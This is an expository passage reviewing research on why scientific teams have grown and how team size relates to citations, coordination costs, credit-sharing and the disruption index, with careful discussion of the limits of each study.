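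Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at journals published in Japan, a country with no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. In these journals, teams grew by about 7 percent more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones. In Japanese journals outside the international rankings, which presumably have more local authors, the difference was about 10 percent. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), also reports the effect in countries other than the United States. The Japanese test weakens the immigration explanation but does not eliminate it, because Japanese journals can print papers by Americans. Agrawal and colleagues do not claim to have ruled it out.

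The result is also less solid than half a million papers might suggest, because the main comparison involves only six subfields. Anything else that happened to three of them after 1990 could look like an effect of Soviet knowledge. Comparing the ten most Soviet subfields with all the others lowers the estimate to about 4 percent, and a version that uses the full ranking shows no clear relation in the worldwide sample. The gap took about eight years to become statistically significant and then kept widening until 2010. A slow response is plausible because doctoral students need time to train, but an unrelated trend could also produce this pattern.

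By a rough calculation, the release of Soviet knowledge accounts for 24 percent of team growth in the Soviet-rich subfields (8 of the 33 percentage points). This figure excludes the effect of ordinary knowledge accumulation, which went on in both groups and so cancels out in the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues are wary of applying the figure elsewhere, because researchers may absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one, and because equipment matters more in most other sciences.

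### The Kinect sensor

Researchers can sometimes buy a tool instead of learning a subject or finding someone who knows it. Microsoft's Kinect was a motion-sensing accessory for video games. After hackers got it to work without the games console, researchers with no background in motion sensing could use it cheaply. *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation* (Teodoridis, 2021) gives the example of Patrick Bouffard, who installed a Kinect on a drone so that the drone could detect and avoid obstacles.

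In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis, who also worked on the Soviet study, treats the hack as a natural experiment because it cut the cost of motion sensing suddenly and for reasons unrelated to researchers' plans. She finds that the cheap sensor replaced some motion-sensing specialists, while specialists from other areas became involved by collaborating with generalists, who have broader knowledge. For example, a physiotherapist might now contribute to a project on tracking movement if a colleague knew enough about both subjects to see the connection.

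This is good evidence that how hard expertise is to acquire affects who works with whom, but weaker evidence that it affects team size. A team that no longer needs its motion-sensing expert should shrink by one only if it keeps working on the same ideas, and these teams seem to have expanded into new areas. Furman and Teodoridis, in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, likewise find that the Kinect led researchers to produce more and to move further from their earlier subjects, especially if they were new to motion sensing.

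The Kinect also makes two of the explanations harder to separate. Equipment may enlarge teams when it is expensive and people have to share it, as with the accelerator, but cheap equipment can also change teams by replacing knowledge that somebody would otherwise have had to learn.

### Later starts and narrower careers

If the burden of knowledge is growing, researchers should start later and work on a narrower range of topics over their careers. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) looked for signs of this among 48,851 mathematicians who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. The average age at a first paper in these journals rose, and so did the number of co-authors. Single-author papers also came to cite more references, an increase that cannot be due to extra co-authors.

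Schweitzer and Brendel (2021), in *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, found similar trends in economics over 45 years and also found that researchers became less likely to change fields. These studies describe trends but do not isolate their cause. Researchers may publish their first paper in a leading journal later because more people compete for space, and reference lists may grow longer because search engines make papers easier to find.

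In *The Specialization of Scientists*, Borjas and Doran followed the careers of 221,843 people working in mathematics or in the mathematical parts of subjects such as physics, economics and computer science, with each paper assigned to one of 63 fields. Those who started in the late 1940s published in about 3.8 fields over the next thirty years, while those who started in the late 1970s published in 2.9. The average researcher took 18 years to publish in a third field in the 1945–56 cohort and about 30 years in the 1969–80 cohort. Later cohorts published slightly more papers, so a fall in output does not explain the narrowing.

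The growth of the research community explains only a little of the increase in specialization. Across 44 countries, researchers in larger national communities covered fewer fields, but the difference was small. Borjas and Doran estimate that a fivefold increase in the number of scientists would reduce the average number of fields a scientist covers in the first twenty years of a career by 0.14.

The narrowing then stopped, although teams kept growing. Researchers who started after about 1990 covered as many fields in their first ten years as those who started just before them, and perhaps slightly more. This is a difficulty for Jones's account if the number of fields in which people publish reflects how much they know. The Soviet result is compatible with the average narrowing having stopped, because it shows only that Soviet-rich subfields narrowed relative to Soviet-poor ones.

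Borjas and Doran suggest that teamwork itself caused the halt, because papers with more authors are more likely to fall in a field that is new to a given author. A mathematician who contributes a proof to a paper on fluid mechanics is counted as having entered a new field, perhaps without learning any physics. Some do learn the new field, since co-authors were also more likely to return to it later in papers of their own. The halt could therefore mean that researchers became broader, or only that teamwork let narrow researchers publish in more fields.

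*The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, by Risha, Lin and colleagues, classifies 2.3 million scholars across all of science by their publication records. It counts someone as a generalist if none of 292 fields accounts for half of that person's papers. The share of generalists fell from about 49 percent in the 1960s to 36 percent in the 2010s, and the share of all-generalist teams fell from 35 to 25 percent. Among scholars with records long enough to follow, 77 percent remained generalists or remained specialists throughout their careers. The decline therefore seems to come mainly from narrower newcomers replacing broader predecessors, which again fits a model in which people settle on their breadth early.

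The size of the decline is less certain. Risha and colleagues use only papers on which the scholar was first author, and their measure is sensitive to the number of these papers. A scholar with three counts as a generalist only if all three are in different fields, while a scholar with thirty can have fourteen in the same field and still qualify. Larger teams leave fewer first-author places per person, so team growth could itself have made researchers look more specialised.

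### Objections to the burden of knowledge

Jones accepts that a scientific revolution can simplify what newcomers must learn, and some critics think this happens often. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's model, for example, had to learn an elaborate system of circles moving on circles. After Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses around the sun, students could skip most of it.

Defenders of the account reply that Ptolemy is an extreme case. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's, because it remains an excellent approximation at everyday speeds. Anyone who devises a replacement usually has to know the old theory well enough to show why the new one is better, so it is mainly later generations who can skip the old one. The longer wait for a third field suggests that mathematicians added knowledge faster than they simplified it, at least for people who started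 before 1990.

Tools are a more serious exception, because they let people use knowledge without learning it, even when the theory hasn't changed. A programmer can build a new service on a laptop without knowing how to design its processor. Similarly, the Kinect let people use motion sensing without knowing how to build the sensor. The burden on a newcomer therefore depends on the amount of knowledge that nobody has yet built into a product, and this may grow much more slowly than the total.

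Ageing populations could also explain a rise in the average age at achievement. A profession with more sixty-year-olds will produce more of its important work at sixty, even if everyone learns as fast as before. This is a less convincing explanation for Jones's finding that laureates became less productive when young, because having more old colleagues does not by itself make a thirty-year-old less likely to have a great idea. The rising age at first publication is also hard to explain this way.

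Older colleagues might still delay younger researchers by occupying the permanent posts and deciding who gets grants. A researcher could then wait years for independence after learning everything she needed. We could not tell from her age at her first major paper whether she had spent the preceding years studying or waiting for a post or grant.

The evidence on ages is also weaker for patents than for papers. Harrison, drawing on a literature review by Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, describes the patent evidence for later starts as more mixed. Jones's figures depend on the small minority of inventors whose birth dates he could find. This is a problem for his account because patents are the best evidence that academic authorship customs did not cause team growth, and later starts are the main evidence that cheap communication was not a sufficient cause. The best evidence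 of later starts comes from universities, where competition for journal space and permanent posts could also have caused them.

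## What a larger team gains and loses, per project and per person

Specialists may need to collaborate, but collaboration also has drawbacks. Researchers can more easily find out whether five people wrote a better paper together than whether they would have produced more by working separately, because citation databases don't record how many months the authors spent on a paper.

### Citations per project

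The 2007 count of papers and patents also measured relative team impact, which is the average number of citations to team-authored work divided by the average for solo-authored work in the same field and year. In science and engineering, this ratio rose from 1.7 in 1955 to 2.1 in 2000. By the late 1990s, team-authored work averaged more citations than solo-authored work in 167 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering and in all 54 subfields of the social sciences.

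Team papers also became more likely than solo papers to be among the most cited. In the 1950s, a solo paper in science and engineering was more likely than a team paper to receive no citations, but it was also more likely to become one of the most cited. By the late 1990s, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. The growing number of team papers cannot explain this change, because the comparison is per paper. In economics, *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) reports that larger teams have written a rising proportion of highly cited papers, but this could be simply because larger teams write a growing share of all papers.

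The advantage of teams did not grow in every field. In biology, relative team impact rose from 0.83 in the late 1950s, when teams were at a disadvantage, to 2.30 in the late 1990s. In mathematics, it fell from 2.54 to 1.67 over the same period. Perhaps the few mathematicians who collaborated in the 1950s were unusually good or worked on unusually popular problems, and the advantage shrank as collaboration became common.

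Teams might do better partly because their members can combine ideas from different subjects. According to Wang and Barabási, papers that add unusual combinations of earlier work to otherwise conventional research are at least twice as likely to become hits, and teams are 37.7 percent more likely than solo authors to write such papers. Colleagues can also catch one another's mistakes.

Both reasons fit the results of *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010), which analyzed more than half a million patents. People who invented alone were less likely to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a very poor invention. Greater risk-taking alone would not explain this pattern, because it would lead to more breakthroughs as well as more failures. Singh and Fleming argue that teams produce more breakthroughs because they have more ideas to combine, and fewer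 very poor inventions because they are stricter about which ideas to pursue. The range of the members' technical experience and the size of their outside networks accounted for part of the difference.

Some of the citation advantage probably has little to do with better research. Self-citation accounts for a small part. Removing citations between papers that share an author lowers relative team impact by 5 to 10 percent in some fields, for example from 3.10 to 2.87 in medicine. Differences in article type are harder to correct for. The data include short research letters as well as full-length papers, and solo authors may write more of the letters. In journals that cover many sciences, relative team impact reached 13.74 in the late 1990s, which seems too large to be explained by the benefit of having a co-author.

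A paper with several authors also has more people to present it at conferences and mention it to colleagues. Patents offer a rough check on how much this visibility matters, because patent examiners add most of the citations and have little reason to favor inventors they have met. In *Revealing the Intricate Effect of Collaboration on Innovation*, Inoue and Liu (2015) analyzed nearly 2 million Japanese and 2.9 million US patents and found that inventor teams did only slightly better than solo inventors after removing self-citations. Average impact rose slowly with the number of inventors, up to about 15. But patents filed jointly by two or more companies received no more citations than those filed by one company, and in the United States they received fewer. The team advantage is much smaller for patents than for papers, which suggests that visibility may account for some of the advantage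 in papers. However, patent citations also measure something different, since applicants have legal reasons to avoid citing earlier work.

### Citations per person

If citations are divided equally between two authors, their paper needs more than twice as many as a solo paper for each of them to receive more than a solo author. In science and engineering, two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s, or 0.65 and 0.87 times as many per author. The second author therefore improved the paper, but each author received fewer citations than a solo author would have for one paper.

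The same division for other team sizes gives the following table, in which a solo author always scores 1.

| Citations per author, relative to a solo author | 2 authors | 3 authors | 4 authors | 5 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering, 1950s | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Science and engineering, 1990s | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Social sciences, 1950s | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
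| Social sciences, 1990s | 1.25 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Patents, mid-1990s | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

In science and engineering, citations per person fall as teams grow, though they fell less steeply in the 1990s than in the 1950s. In the social sciences, teams had overtaken solo authors in citations per person by the 1990s. A five-person patent received only 13 percent more citations than a solo patent, so each inventor's share was less than a quarter of what a solo inventor received.

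Suppose four scientists can each spend a year on one project. Based on the 1990s figures for science and engineering, four solo papers would receive 4 units of citations, two papers by pairs 3.48, and one paper by all four 2.28. For four social scientists, the totals would be 4, 5.00 and 5.04.

This sum leaves out how long each person actually spent. Two people who share a project may each finish their part in half the time, and then have the rest of the year for something else. If a solo paper takes twelve months and each of two co-authors spends six months on a joint one, the pair gets 74 percent more citations for the same total work. If each of them spends the full twelve months, they get 13 percent fewer. The general rule is that a team breaks even with solo authors when

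time per member ÷ time for a solo paper = (citations to the team's paper ÷ citations to a solo paper) ÷ number of authors.

The right-hand side is the number in the table. Two scientists in the 1990s broke even if each spent 87 percent as long on the joint paper as on a solo paper, and five broke even at 52 percent. An author list doesn't show whether a team did better or worse than break even. On a five-author paper, one person may have spent three days running a single test, while a doctoral student may have spent three years.

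The time problem also affects the evidence that fractional output per author has fallen. If people now join more projects but do less on each, dividing credit equally gives the right total but is a poor measure of each person's contribution. Equal division also treats one paper with 200 citations as worth the same as four papers with 50 each, though a funder who mainly wants rare successes may value the single paper more.

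In a review for the US National Academies (*Science Policy Research Report*), Cummings (2018) describes a funding agency official who has $1.5 million left and can fund either one team of fifteen scientists or three teams of five, with equally good proposals. The studies he reviewed mostly find that larger teams produce more papers, patents and citations, but this doesn't settle the choice, because the three smaller teams would produce three sets of results. He found no randomized trial of team size in science, and he recommends that agencies run experiments by randomly assigning proposals to panels that either do or don't consider whether the team's size is justified.

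He also points out that people join and leave during a project. A team could start with five members, lose two before applying for a grant, add two to satisfy the funder, lose another two during the research and add two more to write the paper. The paper would have five authors, but nine people would have worked on it. A project that is going well may also attract people, while a failing one loses them, which would partly explain why large teams have better results.

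### Why researchers may collaborate too much or too little

Scientists may keep writing joint papers, which often bring fewer citations per author, partly because readers and employers give each author more than an equal share of the credit. Suppose two researchers could each write a paper worth 10 this year, or spend the year writing one together worth 14. The joint paper leaves science 6 worse off. If each receives half the credit for it, they get 7 apiece and will choose to work alone, but if each receives 75 percent, they get 10.5 apiece and will work together.

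Giving coauthors too little credit leads to the opposite mistake, where researchers work alone even though science would gain from their collaboration. If the joint paper is worth 24 and each researcher expects 40 percent of the credit, each would get only 9.6, which is less than they would get by working alone.

Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015), in *Exploring Trade-offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied this choice using the annual research activity of 661 MIT faculty members over three decades. Following the same people over time separates the effects of collaborating more from lasting differences in talent. When faculty members collaborated more, their papers tended to be cited more, but each person produced fewer papers when credit for each paper was split among its authors. Bikard and colleagues also infer that the shares of credit scientists actually receive for a joint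 paper add up to more than 100 percent, as in the example with 75 percent each. This inference depends on their model of how scientists choose projects, since nobody observes the credit directly.

*Scientific Teamwork*, a summary of this research from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that a system that generously credits everyone who contributed may encourage people to collaborate when they would produce more separately, so it may have to give some contributors less credit than they seem to deserve. In practice no one sets the shares of credit, which depend on customs that differ between fields and change over time. A young researcher has to guess how much credit a hiring committee will give the third author of a paper.

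### Lost effort and lost coordination

Team members can each produce less than they would alone, even if all are equally able. In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann had men pull on a rope alone and in groups. In the figures usually quoted from his work, each man in a group of three pulled 85 percent as hard as a man alone, and each man in a group of eight pulled 49 percent as hard. The group of eight therefore pulled only about four times as hard as one man alone.

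The men might have been trying less hard, or they might have been pulling at slightly different moments. The psychologist Ivan Steiner (1972), in *Group Process and Productivity*, made this distinction central to his account of groups:

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from working together.

He divided the losses into lost motivation and lost coordination. Which is larger matters because paying each person for their own contribution might restore effort but would not help people who are trying hard at the wrong moment.

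In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins used an experiment on shouting to separate two reasons people produce less in groups: reduced effort and poor coordination. They asked students to shout as loudly as they could, wearing blindfolds and headphones so that they could not tell what the others were doing. In groups of six, each student produced 36 percent as much sound as when shouting alone. When students shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting with them, poor coordination could not reduce the sound, yet they produced only 74 percent as much as when they knew they were alone. Of the 64 percentage points lost in real groups, 26 therefore came from reduced effort and 38 from poor coordination.

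Cummings warns that research is more like other intellectual work than like pulling ropes or shouting. A scientist named on a paper is also easier to identify than one person shouting in a group of six. But science has free-riders too, such as honorary authors, and coordination is likely to be harder when people have to agree on an interpretation than when they only have to agree on when to pull.

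Most of the evidence from scientists themselves comes from surveys. In the studies Cummings reviews, larger science teams reported fewer meetings, fewer activities for sharing knowledge, and more misunderstandings and cultural differences. Cummings counts the fewer meetings as a sign of poor coordination, since members who rarely meet may not learn what the others have found. He rates these surveys as weak evidence about causes.

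His review leaves open why larger teams perform better even though they coordinate worse. The extra expertise and labor may outweigh the coordination losses. Or badly coordinated large teams may never publish, and so be missing from the citation studies. We can't tell which explanation is right from the surveys and citation studies, because they cover different teams and rarely measure both coordination and performance.

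### Communication links

Frederick Brooks ran the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he proposed what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The new people need training, which takes time from the experienced ones, and someone has to divide the work again. There are also more people to keep informed. If everyone on a team of n people has to communicate with everyone else, the number of links is

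n(n − 1)/2.

A team of three has 3 links between pairs of members, a team of five has 10, and a team of ten has 45. Doubling a team from five to ten therefore doubles the hours available but more than quadruples the number of links.

A simple calculation shows what this could do to output. Suppose that everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one hour a week on each colleague. A person on a team of n then has 40 − (n − 1) hours left for research, and the team as a whole has

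n × (41 − n).

| Team size | Links | Research hours per person | Research hours for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 36 | 180 |
| 10 | 45 | 31 | 310 |
| 20 | 190 | 21 | 420 |
| 21 | 210 | 20 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 11 | 330 |

Research hours per person fall from the first colleague onward, while the team's total keeps rising until there are twenty people. The twenty-first adds nothing, because her 20 hours of research only replace the hour that each of the other twenty now spends talking to her. After that, every newcomer reduces the total. A team of ten can therefore be a success as a project and still a loss per person. (The one-hour figure is invented for the example. At two hours per colleague, the total would peak at ten or eleven people.)

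Real teams avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. If thirty people split into six groups of five, each group has 10 internal links. If one leader from each group also talks to the other five leaders, that adds 15 links, for a total of 75 instead of 435. At one hour per colleague, the 24 ordinary members each have 36 hours left for research, and the six leaders each have 31. The total is 1,050 hours, more than three times the undivided team's 330.

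The saving depends on dividing the work so that people in different groups rarely need one another. A large experiment can do this if one group builds the detector and another writes the software, with an agreed format for the data that passes between them. A proof or a theory may be harder to split. If one group's result changes what another group should do next, the news has to go through both groups' leaders, who may not realize it matters. Dividing the work also doesn't speed up steps that have to happen in order. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it.

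### Who is on the team

Two teams of the same size can perform differently because some tasks depend on the best member and others on the weakest. Steiner called a task disjunctive if one good answer is enough, as in solving a riddle, and conjunctive if everyone has to succeed, as when roped climbers must move at the pace of the slowest.

Scientific papers seem to lie between the average and the conjunctive case. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, studied 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They followed people across their various collaborations to estimate an individual citation index for each, and then looked at which combination of the members' indices best predicted the impact of a team's work. Teams had a substantial advantage over solo work, but it shrank as the gap between members grew. The best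 prediction was typically close to the harmonic average, which for two people with indices a and b is

2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b).

If a researcher with an index of 12 works with a partner who has an index of 4, their ordinary average is 8, but their harmonic average is 6 because it gives more weight to the weaker member. The pair would therefore be expected to do as well as two people who each had an index of 6.

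Mixing strong and weak researchers therefore lowers their combined citation impact. Take two people with an index of 12 and two with an index of 4. Matched pairs would have harmonic averages of 12 and 4, for a total of 16, while mixed pairs would average 6 each, for a total of 12. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that researchers in every field tend to team up with people of similar citation impact. But a senior researcher may give a student a safer or less important project than she would start with an equal, so the student's weaker record may partly indicate the kind of project. The student may also learn something that improves her later papers, which the calculation ignores.

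### Flat and hierarchical teams

Teams can also reduce communication by letting a few people direct the rest. An analysis of 89,575 scientists' self-reported work on papers in *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE* from 2003 to 2020 shows a possible drawback. The researchers sorted tasks into leading and supporting work, then divided the number of leaders by team size, so a team of eight with two leaders has a ratio of 0.25.

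Flatter teams were associated with higher productivity for the average author, and hierarchical teams with higher productivity mainly for the people at the top. Work from flatter teams was also more likely to have long-term influence, while work from hierarchical teams tended to get attention sooner. People at the top may therefore see how a hierarchy benefits them and overlook its disadvantages for everyone else. The data do not show that making a given team flatter would help. A project with one big idea and much routine measurement may need a hierarchy, and might have had less long-term influence however its members organized it.

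### New and established teams

People who have worked together before should need less time to understand each other, but they may also have used up the ideas their combined knowledge made possible. Inoue and Liu measured a team's familiarity as the number of patents each pair of its inventors had filed together, averaged over all pairs. If two pairs in a three-person team have filed one patent each and the third pair has filed two, the score is 4/3.

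For US inventor teams, the citation impact of patents fell almost steadily as the score for repeat collaboration rose. For Japanese teams, it rose until the score reached about 10 and then generally fell. After adjusting for other features of the patents, more repeat collaboration was still associated with fewer citations in both countries. Some familiarity among teammates may therefore help, but there is little sign that the benefit continues as familiarity grows.

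They also report that most teams' extremely successful patents were among their first ten. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because few teams file many more than ten patents, so most patents of any kind are among a team's first ten. A team may also patent its best idea first and then patent improvements to it over the following years. Its later patents would then attract fewer citations even if the inventors still worked together just as well.

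### Teams in one place and teams spread out

Teams that span universities have a small citation advantage. Wang and Barabási report that a team from a single university has a 32.7 percent chance of publishing a paper with above-average citations in science and engineering, and a 34.1 percent chance in the social sciences. For teams from different universities, the chance increases by 2.9 percent and 5.8 percent respectively. Distance itself may not explain the advantage, because researchers at elite universities are more likely to work across universities, and someone who seeks out a distant partner presumably has a good reason to want that partner.

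The comparison looks less favorable when the outcome is a breakthrough rather than an above-average number of citations. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) examined 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications and found that teams spread across cities were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. They identified breakthroughs by disruption, a measure other researchers dispute. Members in different cities tended to share late-stage technical work, while members in the same place were more likely to come up with ideas and design the research together.

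This division of labor is a plausible cause. A colleague in another city can run an analysis from written instructions, but early ideas are often too vague to write down, and people may work them out better through frequent, unplanned conversation. Teams that already have a clear idea may also be the most willing to work at a distance, so bringing their members into one building would not necessarily make the idea more original.

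## How disruption is measured and the finding that small teams disrupt

Citation counts show how much later researchers used a paper, but not whether it opened a new direction or refined an existing one. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, a 2017 preprint by Wu, Wang and Evans, compares two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. In the first, published in 1987, Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld modeled systems, such as a growing sandpile, that settle into a state where one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. In the second, published in 1995, Wolfgang Ketterle's group reported turning a gas of sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted seventy years earlier and another group had just produced in rubidium. The preprint reports that most papers that cite the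 sandpile model don't cite its references, while papers that cite the sodium experiment almost always cite the earlier work too.

Review articles summarise other people's findings and often receive many citations, but they rarely change a field's direction, as Evans told The Scientist.

In 2017, Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed a measure, originally for patents, to distinguish inventions that reinforce the status quo from those that challenge it. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reports that Funk and Owen-Smith objected that citation counts miss this distinction. Wu, Wang and Evans were the first to apply the measure to scientific papers.

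### The disruption index

To score a paper, an analyst sorts the later papers that cite it or its references into three groups:

- N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The disruption index is then

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R).

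Suppose a paper has one reference. Later, 6 papers cite the paper but not its reference, 4 cite both, and 10 cite only the reference. D is (6 − 4) / (6 + 4 + 10), or 0.1, so the paper is slightly disruptive. If 4 had cited only the paper and 6 had cited both, D would have been −0.1, even though the paper would still have had 10 citations.

All the papers in the following table have ten citations.

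| Cite only the paper (N_F) | Cite both (N_B) | Cite only its references (N_R) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 180 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

The third count, N_R, is included because a paper has hardly displaced its references if 180 later papers cite them without citing it. A large N_R pulls the score towards zero. Most reference lists include at least one widely cited work, so most papers score close to zero.

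Wu compares a disruptive paper to the moon in a solar eclipse, because it blocks the view of earlier work. Most of the papers in N_B and N_R are usually there because they cite one widely cited reference, so the score depends heavily on whether later papers cite the new paper instead of that reference. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, therefore interpret D as a measure of how far a paper has replaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles.

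Disruption in this sense differs from novelty. Analysts usually measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations in a paper's reference list, which they can do on the day the paper appears. D depends on how later work cites the paper, so a strange idea that nobody takes up may be novel without being disruptive.

Wu, Wang and Evans checked the disruption index against other judgments of scientific work. Nobel Prize-winning papers tended to be among the 2 percent most disruptive, and the index's scores matched the judgments of academics who had proposed examples of disruptive and developmental papers. Review articles fell in the bottom 46 percent, which is weaker support because that is only just below the middle.

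### Papers, patents and copied code

The finding about team size comes from the published version of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. It covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, though only the papers span the whole period. The index is calculated from a network of citations, and the study used a different network for each kind of work.

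Citations between papers were simple to trace because the Web of Science lists the references of about 42 million articles published since 1954, with 611 million citations among them.

The patent data cover about 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2014. Both applicants and patent examiners add citations to a patent, but the study uses only those from applicants, which the records mark separately after 2001. The preprint argues that applicants cite technology they built on, while examiners cite technology that competes with the invention. This argument is reasonable, but the result depends on which citations are used. In the preprint's check on patents from 2009, disruption fell with team size when the network used applicants' citations and rose when it used examiners' citations.

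Software has no reference lists, so Wu and colleagues used copying in place of citations. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users can "fork" someone else's project, which means copying it to build on. They counted project A as citing project B if a core member of A forked B between that person's first and last edits to A. Core members are those who made more edits than the project's average contributor. This assumes that a programmer who copies a mapping tool while building a travel app is probably using the tool in the app.

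The software evidence is much thinner than the headline total suggests. GitHub had about 16 million projects, but according to AcaWiki's summary of the 2019 article, the final network contained only 26,900 of them, about one in 600. In the preprint, 69 percent of the software projects had the maximum score of 1, so the index could not distinguish between most of them.

### What changes as teams grow

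Disruption fell with each added team member. Between teams of one and teams of fifty, it fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. A fall of 70 percentiles would take a paper from being more disruptive than 90 percent of all papers to being more disruptive than only 20 percent. The decline is already visible between one author and ten, so it does not depend on giant collaborations.

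Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, list thirteen ways the 2019 study tested its result for papers. These include comparing papers within the same field, journal, period or level of citation impact, and removing citations between papers that share an author. Disruption still declined with team size in these tests, and the decline was steeper among highly cited papers. The preprint found the decline in 90 percent of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers often publish at conferences, which the data did not cover. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, also find the decline when they use the same formula, but attribute it to larger teams' longer reference lists.

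A paper can be highly cited without being highly disruptive. Solo authors were 72 percent more likely than teams of five to write a paper in the most disruptive 5 percent, according to Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist*. Teams of ten were 50 percent more likely to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were unlikely to be highly disruptive.

In the preprint, solo authors were also as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5 percent most cited. This seems to conflict with the 2007 count by Wuchty and colleagues, in which team papers had a large citation advantage. Part of the difference may be that the preprint leaves out uncited papers. If solo authors write more of those than teams do, leaving them out makes solo authors look more successful by comparison.

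Solo authors and small teams also built on older and less cited work more often than larger teams did. The difference in age is modest. The references in a ten-author paper were about 15 percent younger on average than those in a solo paper, according to a formula that the preprint fits to papers from 2010.

Other researchers were slower to cite work from small teams. Large teams develop ideas that many people are already working on, so their papers have a ready audience. A paper that revives a neglected idea may not have an audience at first, and many such papers never get one. The preprint measures this delay with the "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high if researchers ignore a paper for years and then suddenly start citing it. The average index for papers with one or two authors was four times that for papers with ten.

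In the preprint, disruptive papers were less likely than developmental ones to be among the 1 percent most cited after five years, and more likely to be among the least cited. Their advantage in citations appeared only after about twenty years. A researcher who needs a job or a grant soon therefore has reason to prefer developmental work.

### Is team size the cause?

These comparisons do not show that adding people makes a project less disruptive, because scientists who prefer small teams may also prefer unconventional questions.

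In a preprint, Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing each scientist's papers with one another. They used about 2 million papers by 88,863 people with Google Scholar profiles. D falls by 0.00027 for each additional author across all the papers, and by 0.00018 among papers by the same person. This suggests that about a third of the effect comes from differences between scientists. The other two thirds remains when the same scientist moves between smaller and larger teams.

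Differences in subject explain little more of the relationship between team size and disruption. The preprint summarised the words in each title and abstract as 100 numbers and adjusted for them. Disruption then fell by 0.00017 per additional author for the same scientist. The published article also concludes that topic and research design account for a small part of the relationship.

The comparison still does not account for a project's stage. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that an unconventional idea starts with a few people and attracts more money and colleagues if it survives early scrutiny. A chemist might publish a new reaction with one student, then join a team of twelve five years later to find uses for it. Her second paper would have more authors and a lower D, on much the same subject, even though the larger team had not made her less original.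 Comparing papers by the same author and adjusting for subject cannot rule out this explanation.

The average effect is also very small. Going from one author to ten lowers D by about 0.0016 in the same-scientist comparison, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because most scores are close together, a small change in D can move a paper past many others in the ranking. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, repeated the same-scientist comparison on a separate sample of papers from 2000 to 2005, mostly in biology and medicine. They also found a negative effect, of −0.024 standard deviations, but it is so small that they doubt its practical relevance. Their judgment is fair for the typical paper, but the 72 percent difference in the top 5 percent matters more to someone looking for rare breakthroughs.

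Funding also makes it harder to conclude that small team size causes disruption. The preprint compares 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. Funded small teams were no more disruptive than funded large ones, and the preprint's supplement describes them as slightly less disruptive. If small size alone made research disruptive, funded small teams should have shown the advantage too.

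Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Reviewers may choose cautious proposals, applicants may expect this and write cautiously, or a team may feel bound to the plan it promised. Researchers might also keep their oddest ideas out of grant applications and pursue them in their spare time, in which case the grant would not have made anyone more cautious. The data include published papers but not rejected proposals, so they cannot separate these explanations.

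### Why large teams might disrupt less

The reason for the decline affects whether the finding applies elsewhere, for instance to AI agents, which have no careers to protect. Wu and colleagues propose three main mechanisms, but their data directly measure only part of one.

The first explanation is risk. A large team needs a steady supply of money and successes to pay its members, and a failure damages more careers. Small teams have less to lose. Evans adds that they may also have more to gain from an unusual project, because they cannot compete with large teams at building on established work. The study did not measure how much risk any team took or what happened to teams that failed. On his page *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu says only that the differences are "likely associated with different risk preferences". The result for funded small teams fits this explanation if grants make researchers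 more cautious, but that result does not test the explanation.

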